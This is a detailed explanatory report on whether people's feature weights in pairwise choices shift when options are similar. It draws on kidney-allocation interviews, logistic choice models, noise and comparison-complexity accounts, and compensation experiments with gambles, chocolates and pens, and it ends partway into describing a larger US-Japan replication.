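# Do Feature Weights in Pairwise Choices Shift with the Similarity of the Options?

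## What is a feature's weight, and why was it thought to shift?

Many choices are between two options that differ in several ways, such as two flats, two job applicants, or two patients who need the same organ. Researchers describe each option by its features (a flat's rent, size and distance from work) and give each feature a weight, a number for how much one unit of difference on that feature adds to the case for an option. To find the weights, they use pairwise comparisons, questions that show people two options and ask which one they prefer. Psychologists, economists, designers of AI systems and policymakers all use this method, called preference elicitation.

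The usual methods give each person one weight per feature, so a year on a waiting list counts the same in every comparison, however else the two patients differ. But some people say a feature matters more to them when the options are nearly alike in everything else. If they are right, a feature's weight changes with how far apart the options are on the other features. This report calls this change a weight shift.

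A participant in a study of kidney allocation stated the idea plainly. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked twenty people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. During the last of three comparisons, the interviewer asked one participant, P17, whether P17 was putting more weight on waiting time than in the comparison before. P17 thought so, because "there's less of a difference in the number of dependents" and in the years of life the patients stood to gain. P17 said that waiting time therefore counted for more: "All those factors are more similar or closer to one another."

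### The kidney interviews

Keswani and colleagues conducted the interviews online between January and July 2024 with people in the United States, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They wanted the views of the general public, whether or not a person knew anything about kidney disease. Each interviewee imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewees first discussed which facts about a patient ought to matter, then saw three pairs of patients, labelled A and B, and thought aloud while choosing. Six features described each patient: the years of life the transplant would probably add, the number of dependants, the level of obesity, the hours per week the patient could work afterwards, the years already spent on the waiting list, and the number of past serious crimes.

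The researchers built the first comparison separately for each person. They took two features the person had just called relevant, gave each patient the advantage on one of them, and made the patients identical on the other four. Someone who cared about dependants and waiting time might see a patient with three dependants who had waited one year beside a patient with no dependants who had waited seven. Comparisons 2 and 3 were the same for everyone, and the patients in them differed on many features. The researchers picked these two comparisons to be hard, and people disagreed on both: 14 of the 20 chose patient A in Comparison 2, and 12 did in Comparison 3.

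Both came from an earlier survey by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, where people had often changed their answers to them from one session to another. Two of the pairs in that survey agree with everything the interviewees said aloud about theirs, and they look like this:

| Feature | Comparison 2, patient A | Comparison 2, patient B | Comparison 3, patient A | Comparison 3, patient B |
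|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 25 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Dependants | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years waited | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Obesity level | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |

These figures don't fit P17's explanation well. The patients are one dependant apart in both comparisons, so there was no "less of a difference" there, and the gap in life-years grows from five to ten. Life-years and dependants both favour A in Comparison 2 but favour different patients in Comparison 3, so the two patients may well have seemed closer overall. P17's remark therefore states the idea of a weight shift very clearly but is a rather poor example of one.

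### Weights, scores and probabilities

To say whether a weight has changed one needs a definition of it, and the usual definition comes from the additive model. Take the difference between the two patients on each feature, multiply it by the weight of that feature, and add up the products. The sum is A's lead over B:

lead of A = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Here A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, w₁ is that feature's weight, and the other terms follow the same pattern. A negative total means that B is ahead. The total equals A's score minus B's, where each patient's score is the weighted sum of that patient's own features. In the additive model, then, a patient's score does not depend on the patient they are compared with.

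People are not perfectly consistent, so a further step turns the lead into a probability. The best-known way of doing it is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a paper on chess that Zermelo published in 1928; Bradley and Terry, whose names it bears, rediscovered it independently in 1952. Every option i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

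πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A chess player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. If one calls the logarithm of an option's strength its value, v, the formula turns into

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

which is the logistic function of the difference in value. (Statisticians also speak of a logit model, after the inverse of that function.) Equal values give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The randomness in people's answers, or choice noise, thus shows most where the options are close in value and hardly at all where one of them is far ahead.

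Boerstler and colleagues combined the two steps for kidney patients. They modeled a patient's value as the weighted sum of the patient's features, and the log odds of choosing patient A over patient B as A's value minus B's.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a weight of 0.10 to each life-year gained, 0.50 to each dependant and 0.15 to each year waited, and must choose between the patients in each of two pairs. In Pair 1, B has waited four years longer than A, and the two are otherwise the same. In Pair 2, B has again waited four years longer, but A would gain 15 more years of life and has one more dependant.

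| Feature | Weight | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 0.10 | equal | A ahead by 15, worth 1.5 to A |
| Dependants | 0.50 | equal | A ahead by 1, worth 0.5 to A |
| Years waited | 0.15 | B ahead by 4, worth 0.6 to B | B ahead by 4, worth 0.6 to B |
| Total | | B leads by 0.6 | A leads by 1.4 |
| Chance of being chosen | | B, 65% | A, 80% |

The weights also set the rate at which this person would trade one feature for another, which is the ratio of the two features' weights. Five extra life-years make up for one dependant, since 5 × 0.10 = 0.50, and a year of waiting is worth 1.5 life-years. Doubling all three weights would not change these rates. It would only reduce the noise in the person's choices, so they would choose the better-scoring patient more reliably.

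Waiting time adds 0.6 in B's favor in both pairs. It decides the choice in Pair 1 but is outweighed in Pair 2, so a person with these fixed weights might well report that it "mattered more" in Pair 1. This is one reason to doubt that P17 had noticed a change in weight.

If the weight really shifted, the same person might give a year of waiting only 0.05 in Pair 2, where the patients are far apart on life-years and dependants. B's four extra years would then add 0.2, A would lead by 1.8, and the person would pick A 86% of the time, where fixed weights predict 80%. The trade-off rate would also change, from a year and a half of life for each year on the list in Pair 1 to six months in Pair 2. The gap in waiting is four years in both pairs, so waiting time itself could not explain the difference.

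### What "fixed" assumes

The phrase "fixed weights" covers several assumptions. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) separate them in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, a study of models meant to resemble how people choose between kidney patients. One assumption, which they call noninteractive compositionality, is that the effect of changing two of a patient's features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone. Effect here means the effect on the choice between the altered patient and the original. If transitivity also holds (how A fares against C follows from how A fares against B and B against C), along with two more technical conditions, a patient's value is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature.

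The contributions may still be nonlinear at this point, so that the first dependant counts for more than the second. Linearity is the extra assumption that each additional unit of a feature contributes the same amount, so the seventh year of waiting adds exactly as much as the first. With this assumption, applying the logistic function as the last step gives the model in the example.

A weight shift conflicts with this scheme more deeply than a curve would. In any value-based model, straight or curved, each patient's value depends on that patient alone. A weight that depends on how far apart two patients are cannot be part of either patient's value, because the gap exists only between the two. Allowing weight shifts therefore means giving up the assumption that a comparison only uses values the patients already had.

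Elicitation relies heavily on that idea. In the larger of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, a session consisted of 60 comparisons, but the five features allowed 5.76 million different pairs. A researcher therefore fits five weights to a person's answers and uses them to predict the rest. This works if weights estimated from the pairs a person saw also hold for the pairs they didn't see. If the weight of waiting time rose and fell with the gaps on the other features, the estimate would depend on which pairs the researcher happened to show, and it might be wrong for other kinds of pairs even if the person had answered every question carefully.

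Researchers have so far been more concerned with whether preferences are stable over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated six kidney comparisons across several sessions and analysed the 404 people who had completed at least three. On average, these people changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and they did so more often when some features favoured one patient and some the other. A weight shift occurs between different questions on the same occasion, so a person whose answers never changed from week to week could still show one.

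### Three habits that sound alike

P17 and other interviewees gave accounts that departed from the additive model. Several described habits that are easy to mistake for a weight shift, because a feature such as waiting time counts in one comparison but seems not to count in another.

The most common was small-difference dismissal, which means ignoring a feature because the options hardly differ on it. P18 had called waiting time relevant, but in Comparison 2 ignored it and decided based on life expectancy, because "the difference between the years being on the waitlist is small". Keswani and colleagues found six more people who dropped features in this way. The cause is the size of the waiting gap itself. Someone who ignores any gap of less than three years will ignore a two-year gap whether the patients are otherwise identical or have nothing in common. In the invented example the gap is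 four years both times, so this person would count it both times, with the same weight.

The interviewers did not distinguish very sharply between dismissing small differences and shifting weights, and remarked that waiting time had a context-dependent importance for P18 too. They may have been right, because P18 mentioned the five-year gap in life expectancy at the same time, and a two-year gap in waiting time may have looked small partly by comparison. In principle, though, the two habits are fairly easy to tell apart. One can test for small-difference dismissal by varying only the gap in waiting time, and for a weight shift by holding that gap fixed and varying everything else.

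P4 considered the features in order of priority. Life-years were "the number one priority", and dependants came next, "but that's only if the first factor is close". Suppose P4 counts a difference of up to five life-years as close and ranks waiting time third. In Pair 1 the patients tie on life-years and dependants, so waiting time decides and B gets the kidney. In Pair 2 they differ by 15 life-years, so A gets the kidney and P4 never considers waiting time.

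This is closer to what P17 described, because the influence of waiting time does depend here on how closely the patients match on other features. One could even call it the most extreme weight shift, from everything to nothing, and a handful of answers would make it hard to tell P4's approach from a reduced weight. The difference would show as waiting times grew. If P17's weight for waiting time had only shrunk in Pair 2, each additional year on the list would still make B slightly more likely to get the kidney. For P4, it would make no difference whether B had waited four years longer or fourteen. The dependence is also one-way, since closeness on life-years determines whether waiting time counts, but life-years count the same however close the patients are on waiting time.

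Keswani and colleagues discuss P17's remark alongside another case where one feature affects the importance of another. P2 and P11 held that dependent children matter only when the children are young, or when the patient is young, which they took as a sign that the children are too. A patient's age and number of children are both facts about one person, so a value-based model can accommodate P2 and P11 by giving young parents a bonus that stays the same whoever the other patient is. Such a bonus can't account for what P17 described, which depends on a relation between the two patients.

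### What twenty interviews can show

People seem to know a good deal about what matters to them, so it would be too quick to dismiss all this as stories they make up about themselves. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each with nine features, and then asked how much weight they had put on every feature. The average correlation between these reports and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies with homes, and 0.57 in the one with films. Outside observers who had seen all of a person's choices were noticeably worse at guessing that person's weights.

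P17's claim requires more than that, however. Morris and colleagues checked each person against a single set of weights for the whole task, so their results provide little evidence on whether people can tell when a weight changes from one choice to the next. They leave testing whether people can report a change in how they choose to future work. Their participants were also much worse at identifying their method of choosing than their weights. Between a third and a half correctly reported which of three common shortcuts they had used. This matters because the difference between P4, P17 and P18 is in the method of choosing. Morris and colleagues also point out that choices about other people may be even harder to report on, because people can have motives for not looking too closely.

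The interviews have their own weaknesses on this point. The interviewer used the phrase "more weight" before P17 did, and P17 may have meant only that waiting time figured more in the decision. Most interviewees, shown a list of five strategies, said that giving each feature a priority weight described them best, but hardly any could put numbers to the weights. Each person answered just three comparisons, which is too few to estimate six weights, let alone a change in one of them. The answers are also noisy. In the earlier survey by Boerstler and colleagues, people gave their own more usual answer about 86% of the time on each of the two pairs that match Comparisons 2 and 3.

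We also can't use the head-counts to estimate how common any of these habits is. The interviewers did not word the question about waiting time the same way for everyone, and they stopped at twenty people because they judged the material rich enough by then. That rule is sensible for collecting reasons but not for estimating percentages. Seven people dismissed small differences and one described a weight shift, but the proportions in the population could be quite different.

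The interviews do show that the idea makes sense as a reason to at least one ordinary person. P17 seems to have found it natural that waiting time should count for more between patients who are otherwise alike, and did not offer this as an excuse for a slip. The interviews don't show whether P17's choices, or anyone's, follow that reason. Testing this would require giving the same people a great many pairs in which the gap in waiting time stays constant while the other gaps vary.

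## Could fixed weights produce the same answers?

A person with fixed weights could have said most of what P17 said. Waiting time might settle one choice and not another because of how else the patients differ, because some pairs are easier to compare than others, or because a seventh year on the list counts for less than the first. P17 may also have used "weight" in a looser sense than its meaning in the additive model. None of these explanations requires a patient's value to depend on the other patient, so a researcher has to rule them out before concluding that a weight has shifted.

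### Settling a choice without weighing more

In the invented example, B's longer wait has the same weight in both pairs but decides only Pair 1. It is the only difference between the patients in Pair 1, but makes up just 23% of the total difference in Pair 2, where A's advantages are worth 2.0 and B's wait is worth 0.6. Waiting four years longer raises B's chance of being chosen by about 15 points in Pair 1, from 50% to 65%, and by about 8 points in Pair 2, from 12% to 20%. The effect is smaller in Pair 2 only because the logistic curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards either end.

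P13, another of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees, came close to describing this. In Comparison 3, the two patients' good and bad points seemed to P13 to cancel out, so P13 would "just go with who's been on the waiting list the longest". Waiting time settled the choice because it was the only difference left, and P13 need not have given a year of it any extra weight.

Counting choices across a population can mislead in the same way. Read, McDonald and Cubitt show this in *Comparison-specific preferences* with an example about cars. Cars A and B are very different, and both have steel wheels. A+ and B+ are the same cars with better, alloy wheels, so everybody chooses A+ over A and B+ over B. Yet half of these people might choose B over A+, and the other half A over B+, as if the wheels had stopped mattering once the cars differed in other ways. Fixed values would produce these choices if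 alloy wheels were worth $100 to everyone, while half the people valued A $1,000 above B and the other half valued B $1,000 above A. Nobody would then give up their preferred car for better wheels, even though the wheels were worth $100 in every comparison. Choice proportions alone therefore can't show that a feature has lost weight.

An option can lose even when the feature that favors it gains weight. Read and colleagues point out that many people would prefer a BMW in a year to a moped today, even if the delay bothered them more than it would in a choice between two BMWs. Similarly, if the weight of waiting in Pair 2 doubled to 0.30 a year, A would still be ahead by 0.8 and would get the kidney 69% of the time.

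To separate decisiveness from weighting, one needs a pair in which the other features cancel out instead of matching. In Pair 3, B has again waited four years longer. A would gain 15 more years of life, worth 1.5, but B has three more dependants, also worth 1.5. These patients have less in common than those in Pair 2, yet B leads by 0.6, as in Pair 1. With fixed weights and constant noise, B should win 65% of the time in both Pair 1 and Pair 3. If B won only 55% of the time in Pair 3, decisiveness could not be the reason. Detecting such a drop by the usual statistical standards would take about 400 answers to each kind of pair.

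Some evidence from ratings suggests that weights stay the same while other measures of importance change. *Policy capturing* estimates how much each piece of information, or cue, counts for a person, based on their ratings of many cases. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* reports an experiment with 14 people in which the researchers varied how strongly the cues were correlated with each other. The weight per unit of a cue did not change significantly, but standardized weights and the correlations between cues and ratings did. Both of these measures also depend on how the cues vary from case to case. However, 14 people are too few to rule out a modest shift in weights, and they gave ratings instead of choosing between two options.

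### Easier pairs, steadier answers

Decisiveness can't explain every case, though. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an example that goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, which is like the first but has a bell. The child immediately picks it over the first bicycle, but still hesitates between it and the pony. If the first bicycle and the pony have equal value, the bell gives the new bicycle the same lead over both, and with constant noise the child should choose it equally often against either. So the bell seems to weigh less against the pony. Alternatively, the bell may be worth the same in both comparisons, but two bicycles are easier to compare than a bicycle and a pony.

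To allow for this, one divides the lead by a number s, which stands for the amount of choice noise:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(lead of A)/s))

The calculations so far assumed that s was 1. Suppose it falls to 0.5 when the patients match on most features. B's lead of 0.6 in Pair 1 then acts like a lead of 1.2, and B wins 77% of the time instead of 65%. A researcher who assumed that s was always 1 would conclude that a year of waiting had a weight of 0.30, twice its real weight. In closely matched pairs with small gaps on the other features, the weights of a life-year and a dependant would also seem to double, to 0.20 and 1.00, so the trade-off rates would stay the same. The researcher couldn't detect the mistake from Pair 1 alone, because only one feature differs and there is no second weight for comparison.

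Researchers who fit models to choices know this problem well from comparisons between people. Hess and Train (2017) explain that someone whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model will have small coefficients for everything inside it. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the pure case, in which all of a person's weights rise or fall together and the choices are just more or less random. The mistake is common, and *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, by Davis, Burton and Kragt, gives examples of papers that made it. The noise can also differ between questions put to the same person, which is the possibility that matters here.

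An experiment that Tversky and Russo published in 1969 gave early evidence that similarity affects noise. Prison inmates in Michigan saw pairs of rectangles and picked the one with the larger area. As He and Natenzon describe it, one rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates chose correctly 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67% when its shape was quite different. A logistic model with constant noise would fit these results by giving area nearly two and a half times as much weight when the shapes were similar. Yet the inmates presumably cared about area equally in both cases and just found the difference in area harder to see when the shapes differed.

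Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a measure of how easy two options are to compare. It keeps the weights fixed and divides the net difference in value by the sum of the differences on the separate features, all counted as positive:

|w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …| / (|w₁(A₁ − B₁)| + |w₂(A₂ − B₂)| + …)

The ratio is 1 when every difference favors the same option and close to 0 when the advantages almost cancel out. It is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.0 for Pair 1, 1.4 / 2.6 = 0.54 for Pair 2, and 0.6 / 3.6 = 0.17 for Pair 3. In Shubatt and Yang's model, people choose the better option more reliably as the ratio rises. They would therefore choose B much less often in Pair 3 than in Pair 1, although B's lead and all the weights are the same in both pairs.

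Shubatt and Yang tested the measure by asking people to choose phone plans for an imaginary customer with a known budget and data use. The plans differed in up to four charges, such as a monthly fee and a price for data. Participants could earn more by finding the cheaper plan, so the correct weight for each charge could be calculated. When a question was repeated, people changed their answer about 5% of the time if one plan was at least nearly as good on every charge, and more than four times as often if the ratio was lowest. The pattern remained when they controlled for the difference in cost.

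This is good evidence that trade-offs make people less reliable, but it doesn't rule out other effects. The correct weights were fixed, but the weights people used may have varied from one pair of plans to the next. The ratio also gives an odd result for matched pairs, where only one feature differs. It is 1 however small the difference, so one extra day on the waiting list should settle the choice as reliably as four extra years. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their measure ignores how easily people can see that one option is better.

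Noise can't change which option is ahead. Dividing a lead by s only makes it count for more or less, so the better option is chosen more than 50% of the time, however hard the comparison. He and Natenzon prove a stronger result for models in which s behaves like a distance between the options. If someone chooses X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, these models require that they choose X over Z more than 60% of the time. Conversely, if the choice probabilities for a finite set of options meet this kind of condition, some model with fixed values and variable noise fits them exactly. Finding only that people are surer of their choices between similar options therefore doesn't show that weights shift.

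### Values that level off

The example also assumes that every year of waiting counts the same. Half of the 20 people in the kidney interviews used thresholds or other non-linear rules for some feature. Suppose that n years on the list add 0.3 × √n to a patient's value. Four years against none are worth 0.6, as before, but 16 years against 12 are worth 0.16, or 0.04 a year. If the dissimilar pairs had the longer waits, a researcher who fitted a straight line would see the weight of waiting fall from 0.15 to 0.04. This would average out in a survey that drew every feature at random, but it may not in three hand-picked comparisons.

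A threshold might even explain P17's remark. The interviewers had told everyone that a patient on dialysis lives five to ten years on average, and several people gave waiting time importance only once it reached that range. P7 spoke of "hitting that 5 year mark". If P17's two comparisons were those in the previous section's table, the patients had waited five and seven years in Comparison 2, and five and three years in Comparison 3. For someone who mainly cares whether a patient has reached five years, waiting time separates the patients only in Comparison 3, where P17 reported giving it more weight. This explanation fits the figures better than P17's own, but it is a guess. P17 valued waiting time for reasons of fairness and did not mention a threshold.

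A researcher can exclude this by keeping the two waiting times themselves the same, for example at three and seven years, and changing only the other features. Features can also interact within one patient, as they did for the interviewees who counted dependants only if the patient was young. A long wait might matter less for a patient who stands to gain many years of life, whoever the other patient is. Keeping the waiting times constant would not exclude this possibility, so a stricter test is necessary.

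### What people mean by "weight"

P17 may have taken the question about "more weight" to mean what had settled this case. Psychologists have long known that people use words like "important" in more than one sense. In 1990 Goldstein distinguished a global sense, in which importance is part of a person's general outlook, from a local sense, in which it depends on the options at hand. Even if their weights are fixed, someone can correctly say both that life-years matter more than waiting time in general and that waiting time mattered most in a choice between two patients with the same life expectancy.

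This makes it risky to infer a person's weights from what they call important. Goldstein and Mitzel (1992), in *The relative importance of relative importance*, studied how to infer other people's preferences from their importance ratings and previous decisions, much as an interviewer listening to P17 would have to do. Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007), in *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring importance and found that they lacked validity, largely because different methods measure different things. Methods that aimed at the same kind of importance agreed much better. Curved values add to the difficulty, and *Attribute-value functions as global interpretations of attribute importance* (2012) gives them as the reason that findings on how global and local measures are related have been inconclusive.

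Even specialists sometimes define a weight so that it depends on the options. Fischer (1995) explains in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* that in decision analysis, a feature's weight covers the whole range from the worst to the best outcome under consideration. If each year of waiting counts for 0.15, waiting time weighs 0.6 when the longest and shortest waits are four years apart and 1.2 when they are eight years apart. This weight ought to change with the range, even though each year still counts the same.

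Self-reports still have some value. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, weights measured in different ways, such as from reports and from choices, typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.70. But such figures, like those of Morris and colleagues, cover a whole series of choices, and reports may miss differences between kinds of comparison. When Read and colleagues asked participants in their compensation experiments how important a delay had been, people who had compared the same goods gave nearly the same answers as people who had compared different ones.

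Researchers could learn more by asking P17 how many more years of life the other patient would have to gain before P17 changed their mind. If the answer differed between pairs with the same gap in waiting time, the idea that P17 was only describing what settled each case would not explain the difference.

### What would count as proof

In Pair 1, A would need to gain six more years of life than B to make up for B's four extra years of waiting. In Pair 3, A is already 15 life-years ahead, which balances B's three extra dependants. With fixed weights, A again needs six more to make up for the waiting, or 21 in all. Noise doesn't change this figure, because it doesn't move the point at which the patients are evenly matched. If the weight of waiting fell to 0.05 between such dissimilar patients, A would need only two more life-years instead of six.

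| | B's chance in Pair 1 | B's chance in Pair 3 | Lead in life-years that makes Pair 3 even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, constant noise | 65% | 65% | 21 |
| Fixed weights, noise doubled in Pair 3 | 65% | 57% | 21 |
| Weight of waiting down to 0.05 in Pair 3 | 65% | 55% | 17 |

Doubled noise and a weight shift would produce almost the same percentages, but only the weight shift would change the trade-off rate. A large enough change in that rate can also reverse a person's order of preference. Imagine a pair in which B has waited four years longer and A would gain four more years of life, with everything else equal. B leads by 0.2. In a second pair, A's advantage grows by 15 life-years and B's by three dependants, an exchange that this person considers even. With fixed weights, B still leads by 0.2, and no amount of noise could make A the more frequent choice. With the lower weight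 for waiting, A leads by 0.2. Diminishing returns on life-years would not explain the reversal, because they would make A's last four years worth less.

Both tests would miss a shift that changed all the weights by the same proportion. If every weight fell by half whenever the patients were dissimilar, the trade-off rates and the order of preference would not change, and the choices would look exactly like those of someone with fixed weights and twice the noise. Detecting such a shift requires measuring how strongly people prefer an option as well as which one they choose.

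Read and colleagues do this with compensation, the payment that makes a person indifferent between two options. If, in the four-car example, alloy wheels are worth $100 and A is worth $40 more than B, a person would need $140 to accept B in place of A+ and $60 to accept A in place of B+, for a total of $200. They would need $100 to accept A in place of A+ and $100 to accept B in place of B+, again a total of $200. The sums agree because each is the value of the two cars with alloy wheels minus the value of the two with steel wheels. They would agree in any value-based model in which payments are proportional to differences in value, even if alloy wheels were worth more on one car than on the other, so neither curves nor interactions within an option can make them differ. If the wheels counted for only $50 between different makes, the first two payments would be $90 and $10, so the first sum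 would fall to $100 while the second stayed at $200.

The proviso about payments matters because payments that rose more slowly than value could look like a weight shift. Read and colleagues also allow for payments that rise faster than value, but these could not look like one because they would make the sum for the different makes larger. Difficulty might also distort the payments. Shubatt and Yang's model implies that when people find an option hard to compare with a list of prices, their valuations drift towards the middle of the list. If the middle was zero, this drift would shrink the payments between different makes even though the wheels had lost none of their weight.

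## Do weights shift in controlled experiments?

Researchers have looked for weight shifts mainly in choices between gambles and between consumer goods. Early experiments tested whether a person's preferences across several pairs of gambles were consistent with fixed values. Later experiments with consumer goods measured compensation, which comes closer to isolating a change in weight.

### Nearly matched gambles

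Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, had students at Berkeley compare gambles, each offering a chance to win a prize and otherwise paying nothing. The chances ran from 5% to 94% and the prizes from $3 to $56.70. In each of 225 pairs, one gamble had the better chance and the other the bigger prize. The students picked the gamble they would rather play and rated how strongly they preferred it, from 0 to 80. Forty-eight students did the first experiment. Another 24 repeated it knowing that they would play one of the gambles they had picked for real money, and 40 more compared gambles with losses instead of prizes.

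These gambles have just two features, chance and prize. To test whether values are fixed, the researchers looked at sets of three gambles. If values are fixed and someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, the difference in value between X and Z is the sum of the other two differences. The preference for X over Z should then be at least as strong as the stronger of the other two preferences. This requirement is called strong transitivity, and with constant noise it also applies to choice frequencies. Moderate transitivity, which He and Natenzon link to variable noise, requires only that the preference for X over Z be at least as strong as the weaker of the other two.

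The students' median ratings broke strong transitivity in 32% of the 400 sets of three in the first experiment, in 36% when money was at stake, and in 23% for losses. They broke moderate transitivity in only 4% to 7%. In one set, X was a 52% chance of $3, Y a 5% chance of $31.50 and Z a 9% chance of $17.50, so each was worth about $1.57 on average. The median preference was 10 for X over Y and 22 for Y over Z. Under strong transitivity, the median for X over Z should have been at least 22, but it was 12.

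Y and Z offer almost the same chance of winning. Mellers and colleagues noticed that the violations tended to involve pairs like this, which are close on one feature and further apart on the other. They suggested that a near match on one feature might enhance the difference on the other, which is P17's idea applied to gambles.

The model they fitted to the ratings, however, gives each feature one weight when the gambles are close on that feature and another when they are far apart on it. The fitted weights for gains were 0.11 and 0.32 for small and large differences in chance, and 0.12 and 0.20 for small and large differences in prize. Small differences thus get less weight, which is small-difference dismissal. Z's only advantage over Y is four percentage points of extra chance. If people largely ignore it, Y's bigger prize will make Y seem much better than Z, even if the prize has its usual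 weight. The model predicted violations of strong transitivity in 31% of the sets, against the 32% observed, so it could match their frequency without any shift of weight from one feature to the other.

Variable noise could also explain the violations, since it allows people to violate strong transitivity but not moderate transitivity, which the students mostly satisfied. Mellers and colleagues had hoped to avoid this problem by using ratings. People can be certain that they prefer a trip to Rome plus a dollar to the trip alone, yet rate the preference as tiny. But violations were about as common in the ratings as they usually are in choices, which the researchers took as a reason to abandon fixed values. This is a good reason if ratings measure only the difference in value, but students may also have rated their preference as stronger when they found the choice easy.

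Mellers and Biagini went further in *Similarity and Choice* (1994). According to Read and colleagues, they proposed that the weight of probability rises with the gap between the two probabilities and falls as the gap between the payoffs grows, and that the weight of payoffs does the reverse. The second half of this proposal is a weight shift in the strict sense. Their evidence came from intransitive preferences, on questions built like the bicycle and pony example, and they did not measure compensation. The experiments therefore support the idea but do not separate it very clearly from variable noise, which also explains the child's hesitation over the pony.

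Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, reviewed several decades of research on inconsistencies of this kind and concluded that many are connected and follow systematic principles, so they are not just carelessness. It is harder to say which principle is at work. In 2008 Michael Birnbaum, who had worked on the 1992 experiments, published new tests using gambles for which a similarity model and several leading theories made opposite predictions. But his own preferred theory, in which a gamble's value depends on how attention is divided among its outcomes, made the same prediction as the similarity model. That theory is value-based, so tests on which the two agree can count against other theories without showing that a weight depends on which gambles are being compared.

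### Adding up compensation

Cubitt, McDonald and Read (2018), in *Time Matters Less When Outcomes Differ*, designed a test that avoids much of this ambiguity. It uses two goods, such as a box of chocolates and a fountain pen, each available either now or later. Call the value of the chocolates C if they come now and c if they come later, and the value of the pen P and p. Suppose for the moment that a person prefers either good now to either good later, and that payments are proportional to differences in value. Four payments would persuade this person to accept the later option:

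| Now | Later | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | Chocolates | C − c |
| Pen | Pen | P − p |
| Chocolates | Pen | C − p |
| Pen | Chocolates | P − c |

The first two payments add up to (C + P) − (c + p), and so do the last two. The arithmetic is the same as for the four cars, with a delay instead of steel wheels.

The sums also agree for people who like one good so much that they would rather wait for it than take the other now. Cubitt and colleagues give the example of Bob, who values the chocolates at 50 now and 40 later, and the pen at 25 now and 20 later. He would choose the chocolates later over the pen now, and would need a payment of 15 to take the pen. Because that payment is for taking the earlier option, it counts as −15. His payments are 10 and 5 when the options are the same good, and 30 and −15 when they are different goods, so both sums are 15.

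As with the wheels, the sums match even if people mind waiting more for one good than for the other. Payments that rise faster than value could only make the sum for different goods larger, while a weight shift of the kind P17 described would make it smaller.

The test can detect only relative changes in weight, though, because the payment is also a difference between the options. If comparing unlike goods reduced the weights on delay and money by the same proportion, people would ask for the same payments as before. A shortfall therefore means that delay has lost weight relative to money.

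### Chocolates, pens and a two-month wait

Cubitt and colleagues ran the test online in 2014 with 300 people in the United States. The goods were a Lamy fountain pen and a box of 36 Godiva chocolates, each costing about $30, and the delay was 60 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of the four pairs. People first chose between the two options, then worked through a list that added a gift certificate, rising from $1 to $50, to the option they had rejected, until they were willing to switch. The certificate would arrive after 90 days, later than either good, so nobody could use it to buy the good they had missed. One person in nine received one of their choices for real.

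When both options were the same good, 84% of people chose the earlier one, compared with 56% when the goods differed. As with the cars, that drop isn't evidence about weights, because many people would have wanted the other good. The payments are more informative. On average, people needed to be paid $5.31 to wait for the chocolates and $3.91 to wait for the pen. With different goods, the average was $0.12 when the chocolates came first and $0.86 when the pen did, counting a payment as negative if the person preferred to wait. The two same-good payments add up to $9.22, and the two different-good payments to $0.98. In standardized terms the difference was modest, about 0.30 standard deviations, because people's payments varied widely.

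Read and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with 306 Americans, using the same goods and delay but a different method of finding the payment. Each person made 40 choices, shown one at a time in random order. Half the choices added between $0 and $50 to the earlier option, and the other half added it to the later option. The researchers then calculated the payment that best fitted each person's answers. The choices were hypothetical, but the results were similar. The average payment was $6.07 for the same good and $0.57 for different goods, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The medians were $2.50 and $0.25, so a minority who required large sums accounted for much of the gap between the averages.

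Their second experiment replaced the delay with risk. People chose between getting one good for certain and having a 50% chance of getting a good, which was either the same one or the other one. The sums should be equal here for the same reason. Among the 319 people analyzed, the average payment for accepting the risk was $6.10 when the goods were the same and $1.33 when they were different. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations, somewhat larger than in the delay experiment. A peculiarity in how people think about time is therefore unlikely to explain both results.

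### The larger replication

Yamamoto, McDonald and Read (2025), in *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, repeated the delay experiment in the United States and Japan with much larger samples and registered their analysis plan in advance. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the societies most psychology participants come from.) The goods were again Godiva chocolates and a pen, this time a Parker because Lamy pens are not well known in Japan. In one experiment each person saw only one of the four pairs, as before, and in the other each person saw all four and made 22 choices for each pair.

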